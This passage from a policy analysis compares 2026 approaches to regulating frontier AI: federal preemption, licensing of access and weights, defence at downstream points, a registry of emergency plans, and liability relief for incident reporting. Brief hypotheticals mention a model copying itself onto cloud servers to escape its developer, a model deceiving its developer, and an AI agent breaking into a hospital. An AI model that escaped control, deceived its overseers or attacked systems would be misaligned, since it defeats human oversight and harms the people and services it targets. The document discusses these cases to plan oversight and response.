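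The most detailed attempt in Congress to settle the matter is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, adds that the bill would write existing federal AI programs into law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also require twice-yearly audits of four leading developers, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of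 state laws* (2026).

The suspension would probably cover the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the federal audits applied only to the largest developers, smaller ones would no longer have even the modest transparency duties that California imposes on them. Supporters of preemption want a single national standard, which would spare companies from following several state laws at once. But the 2004 ruling on mortgage lending shows the risk of removing state protections before an equally strong federal rule exists.

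Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but no quick path to a law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, though the results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. The state laws therefore still stand in early December.

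### Licensing access and weights

The Commerce Department has tried licensing twice, in the 2025 rule on closed weights, which it never enforced, and in the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. It cited national security both times. Belfield would instead use licensing to support a safety statute. Companies that refused oversight could not accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, and countries without a certified system of regulation could not import them.

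Restricting access to closed models is worthwhile only while they are better than the models anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test in which the British and American AI institutes gave models 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models turned an average of 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose. Kimi K3, then a new Chinese model due for open release, managed none. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them.

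The burden falls heavily on allies. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June order showed that access is a privilege the producing country can withdraw within days. They advise other countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a fallback. If many countries did this, an American license would restrict less of what foreigners could use.

Supporters of licensing reply that officials need to be able to act quickly. Officials could also exempt trusted allies, as the 2025 rule did for companies from favored countries. But a license controls who receives a model, and the Hugging Face breach involved OpenAI's own models on its own test system. Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators focus too much on the terms of a model's release and too little on how people deploy and contain it.

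### Defending later points

An attacker with a dangerous model still needs a vulnerable target, or DNA from a supplier. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, recommends that companies patch the most important flaws that frontier models reveal, ideally within months, and then install AI systems that continuously monitor for attacks. Sentinel Bio and the Nuclear Threat Initiative want stronger checks on DNA orders, and bills in Congress would extend the checks to privately funded buyers.

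The government has adopted part of this approach. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. In July, the government announced a group through which AI developers and essential services would share information about flaws that AI finds, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

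The work falls on hospitals, water companies and others that did nothing to create the danger, and some can't keep up. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a CSIS newsletter, mentions reports that attacks using AI had raised demand for emergency help so much that major security firms were turning away some victims.

Defenders of this approach can answer that repairing a flaw closes it to every attacker, whether the attacker's model is American, Chinese, open or stolen. This is a major advantage over rules for developers. The approach is weaker against harms that have no convenient point of defense. A supplier can refuse a DNA order, but nobody has a similar chance to stop a chatbot from worsening a user's delusions.

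### A lead agency and a registry of plans

In the volunteer's dilemma, a group does much better if everyone knows who should act. Naming a lead agency makes that clear, but it works only if the agency has the right expertise and contacts. The June order put the Treasury Department in charge of the cyber clearinghouse. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes the choice to concern for the financial sector and to the Treasury secretary's work with AI companies. It lists the choice among the decisions that will affect how well agencies can carry out the order.

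The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, began work in October on a 120-day timetable, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has a more obvious weakness because it doesn't include CISA, the agency that normally works with critical infrastructure on cybersecurity. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result.

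Mengesha proposes a different way to coordinate, a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies, chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan in a standard form, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out conflicts and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

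One scenario might be a model that has copied itself onto a cloud company's servers. The developer's plan might assume that the cloud company will delete the copy within an hour, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order. The registry would reveal this conflict before such an incident occurred.

Mengesha borrows from older systems. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks by a deadline, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to agree on terms during a crisis.

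Companies could still file impressive plans and then ignore them, so Mengesha would have them post bonds that they forfeit if they don't act. If inaction would save a company $20 million, and the authority would detect it half the time, the bond would have to exceed $40 million. Companies are likely to resist such specific commitments, but Mengesha would judge the registry by whether it improves on today's coordination, even if it can't guarantee a good response. Mengesha would also reward good plans with, for example, lighter regulation or access to public computing. Lighter regulation is risky, however, because a company with an excellent emergency plan may still be careless about prevention.

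### Liability relief for companies that report

Sharing information about attacks can also expose a company to penalties. The task force discussed this problem at its November 12 meeting, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Newsroom America reports that the task force then recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. Companies that voluntarily and in good faith report vulnerabilities and incidents would get at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility. The task force also called for clearer reporting rules with less duplication.

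Accounts differ on who would benefit. The CSIS newsletter describes relief for companies under attack, whereas *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (Marchive, 2026) describes leniency toward AI companies whose models carry out attacks. If an AI agent broke into a hospital, the first would protect the hospital and the second would protect the agent's developer.

A presidential memorandum followed on December 7. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, reports that it tells agencies to review their policies immediately and encourage voluntary sharing. 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, cites Bloomberg as reporting that the relief from legal liability would extend to incidents that no law requires companies to disclose, and that agencies would have 12 months to prepare their measures. Companies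 would remain responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat.

The memorandum is meant to expand on a 2015 law that gives companies some protection when they share cyber threat information with the government. That law lapsed temporarily in 2025 and will expire again on December 11 unless Congress extends it. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035.

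Relief from penalties might encourage companies to report attacks. Suppose a power company expects a $5 million penalty for poor security if it reports an attack. If it stays silent, there is a 20 percent chance that regulators will find out and fine it $10 million. Silence costs $2 million on average, so reporting is cheaper only if relief cuts the penalty below $2 million. But that relief also makes poor security cheaper.

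*Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy group EPIC, objects to a Senate bill that would limit companies' liability and states' power to enforce the law, warning that it could make a bad problem much worse. The memorandum is narrower, because federal agencies can relax their own enforcement but can't waive state law or private claims. Relief that covered reporting but left penalties for careless security in place would answer much of EPIC's objection, though some companies would still prefer not to report.

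### The approaches against five problems

The table rates each approach on five problems that current law handles badly. The ratings are judgments based on how each approach would work, not measured results.

| Approach | Published weights | Modified models | Agents across borders | Biological AI models | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair existing law | Weak: mostly punishes misuse afterward | Partial: can cover people who sell modified models | Partial: can broaden reporting, one country at a time | Weak: no regulator to build on | Partial: can clarify when duties begin |
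| Statute with a power to block | Strong before release, none afterward | Partial: can make the original developer test likely changes | Partial: can require safeguards before deployment | Weak, unless it covers specialized models | Strong, if review starts before training |
| License access and weights | Partial before release, none afterward | Weak: people who already have the weights need no license | Weak: controls who gets a model, not what it does | Partial, if officials list the model | Weak: mainly affects foreign staff |
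| Defend later points | Partial: works against any model where a defense exists | Partial, for the same reason | Partial: protects targets | Partial: depends on every supplier screening well | Weak, unless it includes containment |
| Coordinate existing bodies | Weak: prepares a response | Weak: modifiers are hard to find | Strong, if reporting is mandatory | Partial: could link model developers with DNA screeners | Partial: depends on what developers disclose |

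The strong rating for a blocking statute and published weights is the most open to dispute. If American officials blocked a model in January and an equally capable Chinese one became available in April, defenders would have gained three months. That may be enough time to patch the worst software flaws, but not to develop a vaccine. A court might also find that the block violated free speech.

A statute's weak rating for biological models could be raised by adding one clause that copies the lower threshold President Biden's order set for such models. Evo 2 would exceed that threshold. The clause would bring universities and nonprofit institutes under a law designed for a few very rich companies, so the law would need lighter duties for them.

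Licensing arguably affects internal deployment by restricting foreign employees. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two models, and a company with many foreign researchers might have to stop using a model altogether. But a team of Americans could run the same model without a license and lose control of it just as easily.

Defending later points also looks better if the developer's own network counts as one of them. Woodward and Rogoyski call containment a discipline that any organization can practice on its own systems. Better isolation of OpenAI's test system might have stopped the Hugging Face breach, but patching other systems would not show a regulator what a developer's unreleased models can do.

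For agents, the strong rating for coordination is justified only if reporting is mandatory and there is a real effort to look for incidents. A lead agency could not have passed on a warning about the false police tip while Anthropic itself didn't know about it.

### Duplicate duties and stretched laws

Each fix adds to the rules companies already follow. Suppose that in 2027 a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe, and also causes a serious failure of the developer's cloud service in Europe. The company would have 72 hours to report to New York and 15 days to report to California. It might also have to warn a European cybersecurity authority within 24 hours and, if the harm was serious enough, report to the AI Office. Each law defines an incident differently, so engineers might spend the first day answering lawyers' questions instead of containing the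 model.

Pearl (2026) argues in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* that AI-driven compliance has made fixing overlapping cyber rules less important than ever. Software can fill out four forms almost as easily as one, but it can't settle which of the four agencies should take charge, and each might assume that another already has. A single form sent to every relevant agency, with one named as the lead, would reduce the paperwork and still let one regulator catch what another missed. Knowing where the duties overlap would help. Newsroom America mentions reports that the federal government planned to publish, by the end of November, an overview of the laws that apply to American AI developers.

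Agencies can also try to fill a gap by applying an existing law beyond its original purpose. This saves time only if the courts allow it, as they did for greenhouse gases but not for tobacco.

Even when courts let regulators use a law beyond its original purpose, that purpose still determines whom the law covers. For example, regulators could require more safety information in filings for share sales, like the one containing Anthropic's disclosure about automated research, but a developer that never sold shares to the public would make no such filing.
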